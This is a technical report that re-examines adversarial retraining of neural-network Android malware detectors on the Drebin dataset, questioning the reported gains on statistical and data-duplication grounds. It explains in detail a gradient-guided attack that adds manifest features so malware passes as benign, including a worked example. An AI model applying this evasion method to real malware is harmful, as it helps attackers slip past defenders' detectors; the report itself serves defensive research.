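# Retraining Drebin neural networks on feature-addition adversarial examples

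## The Drebin data, the neural networks and how success was measured

Adversarial training is a defence in which the defender attacks a machine-learning classifier, gives the inputs that fooled it their correct label, and trains the classifier on them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) found that at most 20 harmless additions per app would get roughly two-thirds of the detected malware past neural networks that detect malicious Android apps. They then tried adversarial training on those networks. Earlier tests of the defence had used images. Malware authors have a financial incentive to evade detection, so a detector that only appears hardened gives its users false assurance.

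The detectors use static features, which software reads from an app's files without running the app. This approach is old but still in use. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, a 2026 study in *PLoS ONE*, found that watching an app run yields only a small benefit over static features, and that simple, fast models can still detect malware effectively.

### The Drebin dataset

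In *Drebin*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced a dataset and a detection method, both also called Drebin. They started with 131,611 apps collected between August 2010 and October 2012, 96,150 of them from Google's Play Store and most of the rest from Chinese and Russian markets. They sent each app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on a file, and labelled it malicious if at least two of ten common scanners flagged it. They then removed adware because they thought it was too close to the border between malware and legitimate software. That left 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, so 4.3% of the apps are malware.

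The malware samples are unevenly spread across families. TU Berlin's dataset page lists 179 families, but the four largest contain 2,830 samples, about half of the total, according to Arp and colleagues. Members of a family are often the same app repackaged with slight modifications, so a detector trained on some of them can recognize the others more easily. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, list duplicated data among the problems that can undermine published results on Android malware. It is less clear how much duplication matters here, since *On the impact of sample duplication* (2021) found a larger effect on models that sort malware into families without labels than on supervised detectors like the ones discussed in this report. Tegegn and Rubin (2026) name wrong labels and temporal bias as further known weaknesses of such evaluations.

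Arp and colleagues' software describes each app by eight kinds of text string. Four come from AndroidManifest.xml, the file in which every app must declare its components and the permissions it requests. The other four come from the disassembled code.

| Feature class | Read from | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | 4,513 | camera, GPS |
| Requested permissions | manifest | 3,812 | permission to send SMS messages |
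| App components | manifest | 218,951 | the name of a background service |
| Filtered intents | manifest | 6,379 | a request to start when the phone has rebooted |
| Restricted API calls | code | 733 | a system call that needs a permission |
| Used permissions | code | 70 | a permission that the code actually exercises |
| Suspicious API calls | code | 315 | a call that reads the device's identifier |
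| Network addresses | code | 310,447 | a host name or IP address |

The counts come from a preprint by Grosse and colleagues. They add up to 545,220, which is slightly fewer than the 545,333 features the preprint gives as its total, but the difference doesn't affect the results.

Each distinct string has one position in a long vector. That position holds a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it doesn't. Arp and colleagues give the example of an app that secretly sends premium-rate SMS messages. Its vector has a 1 at the positions for telephony hardware and the permission to send SMS, and a 0 at, say, the position for wifi hardware. The vector records only which strings are present, not how often or in what order the app makes API calls.

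The average app has 48 of the 545,333 features, so about one position in 11,000 in its vector holds a 1. Malicious apps have 62 features on average, and the middle half of them have between 35 and 83. Most positions do little to separate malware from other apps, because a network address or a component name often belongs to a single app. When Grosse and colleagues tried dropping the rarest features, the mildest version of their filter left 177,438. The four manifest classes hold about 43% of all positions, and the original attack may switch on only features in these classes.

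### The 200-by-200 network

Arp and colleagues had used a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and flags an app when the total weight of its features exceeds a threshold. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with feed-forward neural networks. They trained variants with one to four hidden layers and between 10 and 300 neurons per layer, but used only the design with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each in the defence experiments.

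A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a learned constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last rule, max(0, z), makes it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The second layer does the same with the 200 outputs of the first. Two final scores come out, z₀ for benign and z₁ for malicious, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities:

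F₀(x) = e^(z₀) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)) and F₁(x) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

The two probabilities sum to 1, so the network classes an app as malware when F₁ is above one half.

The first layer alone has 545,333 × 200 weights, about 109 million, while the dataset has only 5,560 malicious apps. A network of that size can easily fit peculiarities of its training data. To reduce this risk, Grosse and colleagues used dropout, which sets the outputs of half the neurons in each hidden layer to zero during training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one neuron. They chose the other training settings from experience, without an exhaustive search, and expected more tuning to improve the results.

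Grosse and colleagues trained the networks on batches of 1,000 apps and fixed the share of malware in each batch, called the malware ratio. At Drebin's natural share, a batch would contain only about 43 malicious apps, and a network could reach a low average error while missing many of them. A higher ratio gives each malicious app more influence on the weights, so the network tends to catch more malware but also raise more false alarms. For the defence experiments, they used ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

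### Three error rates and the total missed

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unmodified malware that the network misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmodified benign apps that it classifies as malware. The misclassification rate measures the attack's success. It is the share of malware detected before the attack that the network classifies as benign afterwards.

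Grosse and colleagues reported the following results for the 200-by-200 network before any defence was applied. The last column is calculated from their figures using the formula below.

| Malware ratio | Accuracy | FNR | FPR | Misclassification rate | Total malware missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.35% | 9.73% | 1.29% | 63.08% | 66.7% |
| 0.4 | 96.60% | 8.13% | 3.19% | 64.01% | 66.9% |
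| 0.5 | 95.93% | 6.37% | 3.96% | 69.35% | 71.3% |

Accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, is a poor measure on data this unbalanced. A detector that labelled every app benign would score 95.7%, almost as high as the network trained at ratio 0.5. Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. At ratio 0.4, the rate is 3.19%, which means about 3,900 false alarms against about 5,100 correct detections, so more than four in ten alarms are wrong.

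Grosse and colleagues judged their networks comparable to the state of the art, but Arp and colleagues' linear classifier had somewhat lower false negative and false positive rates, at 6.1% and 1%. It was also tested more strictly. Arp and colleagues trained it on two-thirds of the apps, tested it on the remaining third, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Grosse and colleagues trained for long enough for every malicious app to appear in a batch at least once, and they describe no separate test set. Their error rates therefore probably include apps the network had trained on, which would make the rates look lower than they would be on new apps.

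They also give a single figure for each network and don't say how much it would change if they trained the same network again. It could change a lot, since when Alam and colleagues ran one experiment on a Drebin-based dataset with five random seeds, the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one number, ranged from 68.65% to 79.26% across the runs.

The misclassification rate has a peculiarity that matters for judging a defence. It leaves out malware that the network missed before any attack. Those apps already pass as benign, and their authors have no need to change anything. To get the share of all malware that gets through once attackers are at work, one has to add them back:

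total missed = FNR + (1 − FNR) × misclassification rate

At ratio 0.4, the network misses 8.13% of malware before any attack. The attack then succeeds on 64.01% of the malware the network had detected, which is 58.8% of all malware. In total, 66.9% of malware evades detection. That is roughly 450 of the 5,560 malware apps without the attack and another 3,270 with it.

Suppose a defence lowered the misclassification rate from 64% to 58.7% but raised the false negative rate from 8% to 20%. The total share of malware missed would still be 67%, because some malware that previously needed an attack to evade the network would now be missed without one. A network that flagged every app would have a misclassification rate of zero, but it would be useless because it would also flag every benign app. A drop in the misclassification rate therefore means little without the same network's false negative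 and false positive rates.

### Adversarial examples, white-box attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network put it in another class, and for every network they studied they found changes that people could hardly see. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the phenomenon to work from 2004 in which researchers got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen edits. Malware is more like spam than pictures in that the changes don't have to be hard to see, because hardly any user reads an app's manifest. However, the changed app must still run and do its harm.

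A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the classifier, which Biggio and Roli say covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. With the parameters, an attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how much changing each input feature would shift the network's output. Grosse and colleagues' attack uses these gradients to choose which features to add. Few malware authors will have such access to a commercial detector, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the usual reason for studying these attacks, which is to test systems and defences against worst-case adversaries. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, whose designers know which defence is in place. Full knowledge does not guarantee the worst case, however. An attack that follows one search rule will find some evasive versions of an app and miss others, so its misclassification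 rate is a lower limit on what a better attack with the same permitted changes could achieve. Robustness means correct classification under every change the attacker may make, which is a much stronger property than a low misclassification rate against one attack.

Szegedy and colleagues also fed their adversarial examples back into training. They kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of the pool with new ones, and mixed it into the ordinary training data. Their aim was better performance on ordinary inputs. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the test error of a small network came out below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of that size with only a conventional penalty on large weights. Each example took a costly optimisation to produce, which kept the method impractical until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,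 found a cheap substitute. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the network's training loss J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its altered copy, and they kept generating new altered copies against the current version of the network. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both rates were measured on digits altered with the same fast method used to make the training examples. The network's average confidence on the digits it still got wrong was 81.4%.

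Retraining on adversarial examples, like adversarial examples themselves, goes back to spam filtering. Biggio and Roli credit Dalvi and colleagues with a 2004 classifier that was repeatedly retrained on simulated attacks, and note that defences of this type have no formal guarantee of robustness. NIST nonetheless counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, usually with some loss of accuracy on clean data, and describes it as generating new examples throughout training. Grosse and colleagues used a much shorter version, one-round retraining, in which they crafted one set of examples against a finished network and then trained it briefly on them.

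## How the saliency-guided attack adds features

What a network can learn from one round of retraining depends on the changes the attack makes. Grosse and colleagues used saliency-guided feature addition, which they adapted from a method for fooling image classifiers. The attack repeatedly adds the absent feature that most favours the benign class.

### The saliency map method for images

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used gradients to alter images, as the fast gradient sign method does, but tried to push each image into a chosen target class t while changing as few pixels as possible. For each pixel i and class j, they computed ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the network's output for class j changes as the pixel gets brighter. The matrix of these rates is the network's Jacobian.

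A small, well-placed change to an input can greatly change a network's output. Their paper gives the example of a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input held at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95.

A saliency map condenses the Jacobian into one score per pixel:

S(x, t)[i] = 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

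S(x, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise

A pixel gets a high score if brightening it raises the output for the target class and lowers the combined output for all the others. Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs, adding up the two pixels' derivatives. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and another has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails to meet one condition, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both.

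Their attack set the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removed both from the candidates, recomputed the map and repeated the process. It stopped when the network put the image in the target class or when the attack had changed 14.5% of the pixels, and it never reversed a change. In 270,000 attempts on handwritten digits, it succeeded 97.10% of the time. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Malware is harder to alter than pictures, and Papernot and colleagues thought that needing so few changes would make attacks on such inputs much easier.

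### Adapting the method to Android apps

A malware detector has only two classes, which simplifies the saliency map. Because F₀ and F₁ sum to 1, anything that raises the benign probability F₀ lowers the malicious probability F₁ by the same amount. The score of a feature with a positive gradient is therefore (∂F₀/∂xⱼ)². Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the attack can pick the feature with the largest ∂F₀/∂xⱼ without using the map or feature pairs.

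Grosse and colleagues also had to change how the attack can modify an input. A pixel can take any brightness between 0 and 1, but an app either has a feature or lacks it, so each step must flip a feature's value between 0 and 1. They saw this as a difficulty, since a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and may not accurately predict the effect of a large one. The difference from images is smaller in practice, because Papernot and colleagues had already moved pixels to full brightness in a single step to avoid altering more of them.

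The malware attack only adds features, since removing one could break the app or disable its harmful behaviour. This restriction may not weaken the attack much. When Papernot and colleagues darkened pixels instead of brightening them, their success rate fell to 64.7%. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, found a smaller difference in the same direction on a version of Drebin reduced to 500 features. Adding features caused 32.8% of the malware to be classed as benign, compared with 25.4% for removing them.

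The attack adds only manifest features because a new manifest entry takes one extra line and, according to Grosse and colleagues, doesn't interfere with how the app works, whereas changes to the code need more care. This restriction leaves about 233,700 features to choose from, minus the few an app already has. The researchers ran the attack on feature vectors and describe no test of rebuilding and running the altered apps.

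It also means the attack leaves all the evidence from the code in place, and that evidence seems to protect the network somewhat. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks on manifest features alone, the misclassification rate rose to as much as 99%.

### The loop and a worked example

The attack takes a malicious app that the network detects and repeats four steps:

1. Compute ∂F₀/∂xⱼ for every feature at the app's current feature vector.
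2. Among the manifest features that the app lacks, find the one with the largest gradient. If even that gradient is not positive, give up.
3. Switch that feature on.
4. Stop if the network now classes the app as benign, or if the attack has added 20 features. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A single gradient computation ranks all the candidate features, which makes the attack practical. Trying every combination would be impossible, since there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to choose 20 features out of 233,700. The attack adds whichever single feature looks best at each step, so it can miss combinations that would have worked.

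An invented network with five features, A to E, shows the loop at work. The app has feature A, which comes from its malicious code. It lacks B, C and D, which are manifest features, and E, which is a code feature. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2A − 3B − 2C − 4E)

h₂ = max(0, 2A − 1.5D)

The malicious score is z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and the benign score is fixed at z₀ = 1. Before the attack, feature A is 1 and all other features are 0, so both neurons output 2 and the malicious score is 4. The softmax function turns the gap of 3 between the scores into a benign probability of 0.047.

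The gradient of the benign probability is

∂F₀/∂xⱼ = F₀ · F₁ · ∂(z₀ − z₁)/∂xⱼ

The factor F₀ · F₁ is the same for every feature, so the ranking depends only on how much each feature changes the gap between the two scores.

| Feature | May the attack add it? | Gradient in round 1 | Gradient in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no, already present | −0.181 | −0.393 |
| B | yes, until round 1 adds it | 0.136 | 0 |
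| C | yes | 0.090 | 0 |
| D | yes | 0.068 | 0.295 |
| E | no, a code feature | 0.181 | 0 |

In round 1, E has the largest gradient but is off limits, so the attack adds B. The first neuron's sum drops from 2 to −1, and its output becomes 0. The gap between the scores shrinks from 3 to 1, and the benign probability rises to 0.269. Based on the gradient, the gap should have shrunk by 3. It shrank by only 2 because switching a whole bit pushed the neuron's sum below zero, and a neuron of this type can't output less than zero.

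The network still classes the app as malware, so the attack recomputes the gradients. C ranked second in round 1, but it acts only through the first neuron, which is now off, so C's gradient is 0. An attack that kept using its first ranking would have wasted an addition on C. D now ranks first, and adding it lowers the second neuron's output from 2 to 0.5. The malicious score is now 0.5 against a benign score of 1, which gives a benign probability of 0.622, so the attack stops after two additions.

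Removing A would have achieved the same result in one step, but the app would no longer do what its author wanted.

### The budget of 20 additions

Grosse and colleagues limited the number of features the attack could add. Many attacks on images instead limit the largest change to any one pixel, but that limit would be useless for yes-or-no features because any change to a feature is a change of 1.

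They chose 20 based on how many features apps in Drebin have, reasoning that an app of average size would still fall within the middle half of the distribution after 20 additions. This is barely true for malware, where the additions take the average app from 62 features to 82 and the middle half ends at 83. It isn't true for the dataset as a whole, where they take the average app from 48 features to 68 and the middle half ends at 61.

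The budget thus keeps an average malicious app from becoming conspicuously large. It barely reflects what an attacker could do, since manifest entries are easy to add and the largest malicious app in Drebin has 666 features. The limit on images was better supported. Papernot and colleagues found that allowing more than 14.5% of the pixels to change hardly increased the success rate. They also showed people altered digits, and people still read about 90% of them correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels.

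Grosse and colleagues report no rates for budgets above 20. A larger budget could raise the misclassification rate but not lower it, because the attack would make the same first 20 additions and then keep adding features to the apps that were still detected.

### Results on undefended networks

On the 200-by-200 network, the attack succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the detected malware and added 13 to 15 features per app on average. Grosse and colleagues call this average the distortion. The first three columns below are their figures.

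| Malware ratio | Misclassification rate | Distortion | Additions per success if every failure counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.08% | 14.52 | 11.3 |
| 0.4 | 64.01% | 14.84 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 69.35% | 13.47 | 10.6 |

The last column is there because Grosse and colleagues don't say whether the distortion includes failed attempts. For images, Papernot and colleagues reported an average distortion of 4.44% of pixels with failures and 4.02% without. The difference was small because few attempts failed. About a third failed in the malware experiments, so the difference there could be much larger. If the reported averages include those failures, and each failure used all 20 additions, a successful evasion took 11 or 12 additions on average instead of 13 to 15.

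The results for other network designs suggest that the average distortion may include failed attacks. Networks that the attack rarely fooled tend to have high distortions, and those it fooled most often have low ones, as would happen if each failure counted as 20. This isn't proof, since a network that is harder to fool may also require more additions for each success. If failures are in the average, a defence that stops more attacks will raise the distortion even if the attacks that still succeed need as few additions as before, so the higher distortion would not be separate evidence that the defence works.

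Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 undefended networks, and the misclassification rates ranged from 35.31% to 84.05%. Their text gives a minimum of 50%, but three networks in their results are below that. They found no rule connecting a network's design to its resistance. For example, the rate for networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each was 69.62% at a malware ratio of 0.3, 55.88% at 0.4 and 84.05% at 0.5.

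The lowest rate came from a network with 200 neurons in the first layer and 10 in the second, trained at a ratio of 0.4. The rate for the 200-by-200 network trained at the same ratio is almost 29 percentage points higher. The smaller network makes more errors on unmodified apps, missing 10.81% of malware and flagging 5.82% of benign apps, compared with 8.13% and 3.19% for the larger one. Even so, only 42% of all malware gets past the smaller network under attack, compared with 67% for the larger one. With differences this large between undefended networks, a drop of a few points after retraining is hard to attribute to the retraining unless it shows up again in repeated runs.

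Podschwadt and Takabi got a much lower figure when they ran the attack on a network with four hidden layers and only 500 input features. With up to 25 additions allowed, 32.8% of the malware was classed as benign, apparently including the 5.6% that the network missed without any attack. The average number of changes was 1.89, but it would have been far higher if most failed attempts had used all 25 additions and counted towards the average. So either the average excludes failures, or most of them ended early because no remaining feature had a positive gradient.

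In the same experiments, Podschwadt and Takabi added features at random instead of choosing the one with the largest gradient. This let 6.0% of the malware pass as benign, hardly more than without an attack. A network that withstands random additions can therefore still be easy to evade with features chosen by gradient.

### Only 89 features

The attack by Grosse and colleagues could add any manifest feature that an app lacked, but they later found that it had used only 89. They reported this as 0.0004% of the manifest features, but 89 out of about 233,700 is 0.04%. They probably added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0004 without converting it.

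The attack used even those 89 features very unevenly. About a quarter of them appeared in more than 1,000 altered apps each. At each of the three malware ratios, the attack added one particular feature to more than 80% of the malware.

This is partly because most manifest features are component names, many of which occur in only one app, so a network has little chance to learn that they indicate benign software. The network's linearity probably contributes too, because the two final scores change linearly with the input across apps that activate the same neurons, which gives all those apps the same ranking of features. Similar malicious apps often share most of their active neurons, so the attack adds many of the same features to them.

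Deleting the 89 features from the detector's input may not be enough, because the attack would compute new gradients on the new network and choose from the remaining features. Experiments with smaller feature sets also give little reason to expect deletion to help. Grosse and colleagues trained networks on only the features that carried the most information about whether an app was malware. With up to about 1,600 such features, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed fewer additions, about 12.5 on average. They think each remaining feature had more influence on the result, which made evasion easier. Podschwadt and Takabi, however, suggest that their 500-feature network resisted better because the attack had fewer features to choose from. The two experiments used different networks and feature-selection methods, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

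Because the attack adds so few distinct features, the altered apps used for retraining vary much less than one would expect from their number. The malware differs from app to app, but the added features are mostly the same. A network can learn to classify these examples correctly by no longer treating a few dozen features as signs of a benign app, while its response to the other 233,600 or so manifest features may hardly change. An attacker who computes new gradients on the retrained network can look for replacements among those other features.

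## The retraining experiment and its numbers

Grosse and colleagues retrained their 200-by-200 networks on altered malware and then attacked the networks again. In their example, the misclassification rate fell from 73% to 67%, and they concluded that retraining had achieved a "consistent reduction" across networks. Their figures support this only weakly, because some networks became easier to evade and the starting rate of 73% conflicts with their results table.

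### One extra batch of training

The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a network on the original benign and malicious apps.
2. Run the attack on the finished network to craft 20, 100 or 250 altered malware apps.
3. Label these apps as malicious and mix them with benign apps at the network's usual malware ratio.
4. Train the network for one more epoch, meaning one pass, on that single batch.
5. Attack the retrained network and compare the result with the original network's.

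Grosse and colleagues describe the batch as containing no unaltered malware. On that assumption, a batch with n altered apps and a malware ratio of r needs n(1 − r)/r benign apps, so 100 altered apps at a ratio of 0.3 need about 233. The other batch sizes can be calculated the same way.

| Malware ratio | With 20 altered apps | With 100 altered apps | With 250 altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47 benign, 67 in total | 233 benign, 333 in total | 583 benign, 833 in total |
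| 0.4 | 30 benign, 50 in total | 150 benign, 250 in total | 375 benign, 625 in total |
| 0.5 | 20 benign, 40 in total | 100 benign, 200 in total | 250 benign, 500 in total |

Retraining was very brief compared with the original training. The original networks trained on batches of 1,000 apps, apparently for ten epochs on each. At ratio 0.3, a batch contains 300 malicious apps, so covering all 5,560 takes at least 19 batches, or at least 190 passes at ten epochs each. Retraining with 100 altered apps added one pass over a batch a third as large.

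Grosse and colleagues don't say whether the network processed the extra batch in one go or in smaller pieces, so it isn't clear whether more altered apps meant more retraining. If the network processed the batch in one go, it adjusted its weights only once. Gradient descent usually averages over the batch, so 250 altered apps would have moved the weights about as far as 20, but in a more representative direction. If the software split the batch, a larger batch would have led to more adjustments. Grosse and colleagues also don't say how they picked the malware to alter.

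### Nine retrained networks

Combining three malware ratios with three numbers of altered apps gives nine retrained networks. Grosse and colleagues plotted the results for all nine but gave numbers in the text for only some, so the table describes the rest in words.

| Malware ratio | Original rate, as given in the text | After 20 altered apps | After 100 | After 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | lower | 67% | up to 79% |
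| 0.4 | no figure | lower | lower | up to 79% |
| 0.5 | 69% | about the same | about the same | 68% |

The rate fell for five networks, hardly changed for two and rose for two. Retraining on the largest number of altered apps gave the worst results at ratios 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.5 it gave the only improvement, of one percentage point.

"Consistent reduction" is accurate only in the sense that, at each ratio, at least one of the three retrained versions did better than the original. Chance alone would often produce this result. If retraining did nothing useful and each rate was equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least one of the three versions would improve at a given ratio with a probability of 7/8, and this would happen at all three ratios about 67% of the time. A defender also can't choose the best version without running the attack on all of them, since no single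 number of altered apps helped at every ratio.

The drop in the attack's success rate from 73% to 67% would matter somewhat if it were real. The original network at ratio 0.3 detects about 5,020 of the malicious apps, so six percentage points is about 300 apps. If the false negative rate stayed at 9.73%, the total share of malware missed under attack would fall from 75.6% to 70.2%.

Retraining may have changed the false negative rate. Grosse and colleagues plotted this rate for the retrained networks without giving values in the text, and they report no false positive rates after retraining. The second omission is more serious because the extra batch trains the network to associate the features that the attack adds with malware, and many benign apps have those features too. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the network labeling more apps as malware, including benign ones.

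The paper also reports that the attack had to add more features on average wherever retraining with 20 or 100 altered apps lowered its success rate. If that average includes failed attempts, a drop of six percentage points in the success rate would by itself raise the average by about half a feature.

### Where the 73% came from

In their results table for undefended networks, Grosse and colleagues give a misclassification rate of 63.08% for the 200-by-200 network at ratio 0.3, about ten points below the 73% they give as the original rate in the retraining experiment. One would expect the two figures to match, because they had said the baselines for their defence experiments would be networks with the same design and malware ratios. Compared with 63%, a rate of 67% after retraining would be an increase of four points.

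The original rates in the text and the table match at ratio 0.5 (69% and 69.35%), but the text gives no original rate for ratio 0.4. If the table's 64.01% is the right comparison, retraining with 250 altered apps made the network easier to evade, by up to 15 percentage points.

The simplest guess at the reason for the mismatch is a misprint, with 73% written for 63%. The rate would then have risen from 63% to 67%, the opposite of what Grosse and colleagues say the example shows, unless the 67% is also ten points too high and the rate fell from 63% to 57%.

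They may also have trained a second network at a malware ratio of 0.3 for this experiment. The drop from 73% to 67% would then be the change in one network's rate after retraining. But two networks with the same design and malware ratio would have differed by ten points before retraining, which is more than retraining changed the rate.

In a test of smaller feature sets elsewhere in the preprint, Grosse and colleagues say that the attack on the regular network at ratio 0.5 succeeded for 62% of malware, with around 15 additions on average. Their results table gives 69.35% and 13.47 additions for what should be the same network. One mistyped digit wouldn't explain both differences, so they may well have trained some of these networks more than once.

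The retraining experiment may also have used a different selection of malware for its attacks. The 73% and 67% would then be comparable with each other but not with the figures in the table.

The 2017 conference version of the paper has the same mismatch, and at least one later survey repeats it. Li (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity*, summarises the preprint and the conference version as though they were separate studies. Li's summary of the conference version gives a rate of 63% for the undefended network and, three sentences later, a drop from 73% to 67% at ratio 0.3. Li doesn't comment on the difference or mention the increases to 79%. The survey also describes retraining as more effective than defensive distillation, even though distillation lowered the rate to around 40% in the same paper.

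### How much of the change could be chance

Suppose the 73% and the 67% are both correct. They could still differ partly by chance, because a misclassification rate depends on which apps the researchers happened to attack. If the attack succeeds on a share p of n apps, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate contains the underlying rate about 95% of the time. Grosse and colleagues don't say how many apps they attacked after retraining. If they attacked all the malware the network detected, the number was about 5,000. They might have used a smaller sample, as Alam and colleagues did in a separate evasion test, with 500 malware apps per model.

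| Apps attacked | Standard error of a 67% rate | 95% range | Margin for the difference between 73% and 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 65.7% to 68.3% | ±1.8 points |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 62.9% to 71.1% | ±5.7 points |

A drop of six points is much too large to be sampling error with 5,000 apps, but only just outside the margin of error with 500. The drop from 69% to 68% at ratio 0.5 is within the margin for both sample sizes.

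The last column is calculated as if the two attacks used separate samples. If Grosse and colleagues attacked the same apps before and after retraining, the margin would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because most apps would probably have had the same outcome both times.

However, this calculation leaves out the training itself, which is probably the larger source of chance. A network's final weights depend on its random starting weights, on which neurons dropout switches off, and on which apps are in each batch. Retraining adds more randomness through the choice of malware to alter. Only repeated runs can show how much this randomness affects the results, and Grosse and colleagues report a single result for each setting, without error bars.

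Alam and colleagues trained a standard feed-forward network five times on newer apps described by Drebin's feature types, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the false negative rate was 4.1 percentage points, or 2.1 after they removed duplicate apps. With the larger figure, two separately trained networks would differ by about 4.6 points on average. The comparison is indirect, because these figures are for unmodified malware and because a retrained network starts from the original's weights, so the two share much of their random variation. It still suggests that a six-point change in one network is weak evidence that retraining had an effect.

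Grosse and colleagues also do not describe a separate set of malware for the second attack, so it may have included the 100 apps they had altered for the retraining. This alone could explain only a small part of the result. Those apps are 2% of the roughly 5,000 detected, so if the retrained network resisted the attack on all of them and was otherwise unchanged, the rate would drop by at most two points. The effect could be larger if many other apps in the dataset were copies of those 100.

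### Duplicate apps in Drebin

Drebin contains many copies. Alam and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that compared the malware by its opcodes, the low-level instructions in its code, and found that only 50.65% of the samples were unique. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, got nearly the same result, with 2,859 distinct opcode sequences among the 5,560 malicious apps. They also found that 40% of the samples have the same executable file as at least one other sample. The copies are easy to miss because a malware author can repackage an app with new images or other resources without changing its code. The new package then has a different hash value, the fingerprint that researchers normally use to find duplicates.

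Most groups of copies are small, but a few are very large. Zhao and colleagues found 128 samples, all with the package name com.soft.android.appinstaller, that share one executable file. In the large FakeInstaller family, the duplication rate for executable files is 82%.

Copies could distort a retraining experiment. If the researchers alter one member of a group of copies for the retraining and then attack the others, the network has in effect already seen the test malware. The measured rate would then be lower than for unfamiliar malware.

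Copies also make the measurement less precise. The attack is deterministic, so two apps with the same feature vector get the same additions and the same outcome. The 128 samples that share one executable file have the same code features, and if their manifests match too, the attack succeeds on all of them or none. That one group could move the misclassification rate by about 2.6 points, which is more than the whole change at ratio 0.5 and over two-fifths of the change at ratio 0.3. The standard errors above are therefore too small. If every attacked app had one copy, only 2,500 of the 5,000 outcomes would be independent, and the standard error would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 points. Larger groups would raise it further.

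In Alam and colleagues' newer data, 348 of the 385 malware samples from January 2021 had the same feature vector. Five networks that differed only in their random seed got F1 scores of 93.7%, 94.0%, 24.8%, 24.6% and 21.4% for that month, depending mainly on whether they classified that vector as malware.

Studies differ on how much duplicates affect ordinary detection. Zhao and colleagues trained a support vector machine on Drebin malware and an equal number of benign apps. Its F1 score for malware was 96.8% on a random selection of samples and 95.7% when no two samples had the same executable file, so duplicates made little difference. Alam and colleagues found that removing duplicates lowered the score of the same type of classifier from 63.6% to 46.6%. They used newer apps and tested on malware that appeared after the training data, whereas Zhao and colleagues split their samples at random.

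*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports both kinds of result on a single malware collection, MOTIF. Removing duplicates didn't lower the score of a classifier that used feature vectors, but it took ten points off the score of one that used pictures made from the same files. The paper argues that researchers must measure the effect separately for each benchmark.

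These comparisons are about detecting unmodified malware, so they don't show how much duplicates affected the retraining results. One could find out by repeating the experiment with one app per distinct feature vector and attacking only apps not used in the retraining. The answer would also be useful for other work, because Drebin is still widely used. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) reviewed 158 papers that propose Android malware detectors and found that 37% used Drebin's malware, more than any other collection.

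### The tests with fewer features

Before retraining the networks, Grosse and colleagues tried to make them harder to evade by giving them fewer features. They hoped this would make the networks less sensitive to changes and leave the attacker fewer features to add. Instead, the networks mostly became easier to evade, both in the test with manifest features alone, where the misclassification rate reached 99%, and in other tests.

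Dropping the rarest features lowered the misclassification rate by around eight points in one network. Grosse and colleagues dismissed this as an exception because they didn't see it consistently across networks. That seems right, but the best result they report for retraining was a smaller drop, also in a single network, and the effect of retraining varied from one ratio to the next. By the standard they applied to feature reduction, they should have been more cautious about retraining.

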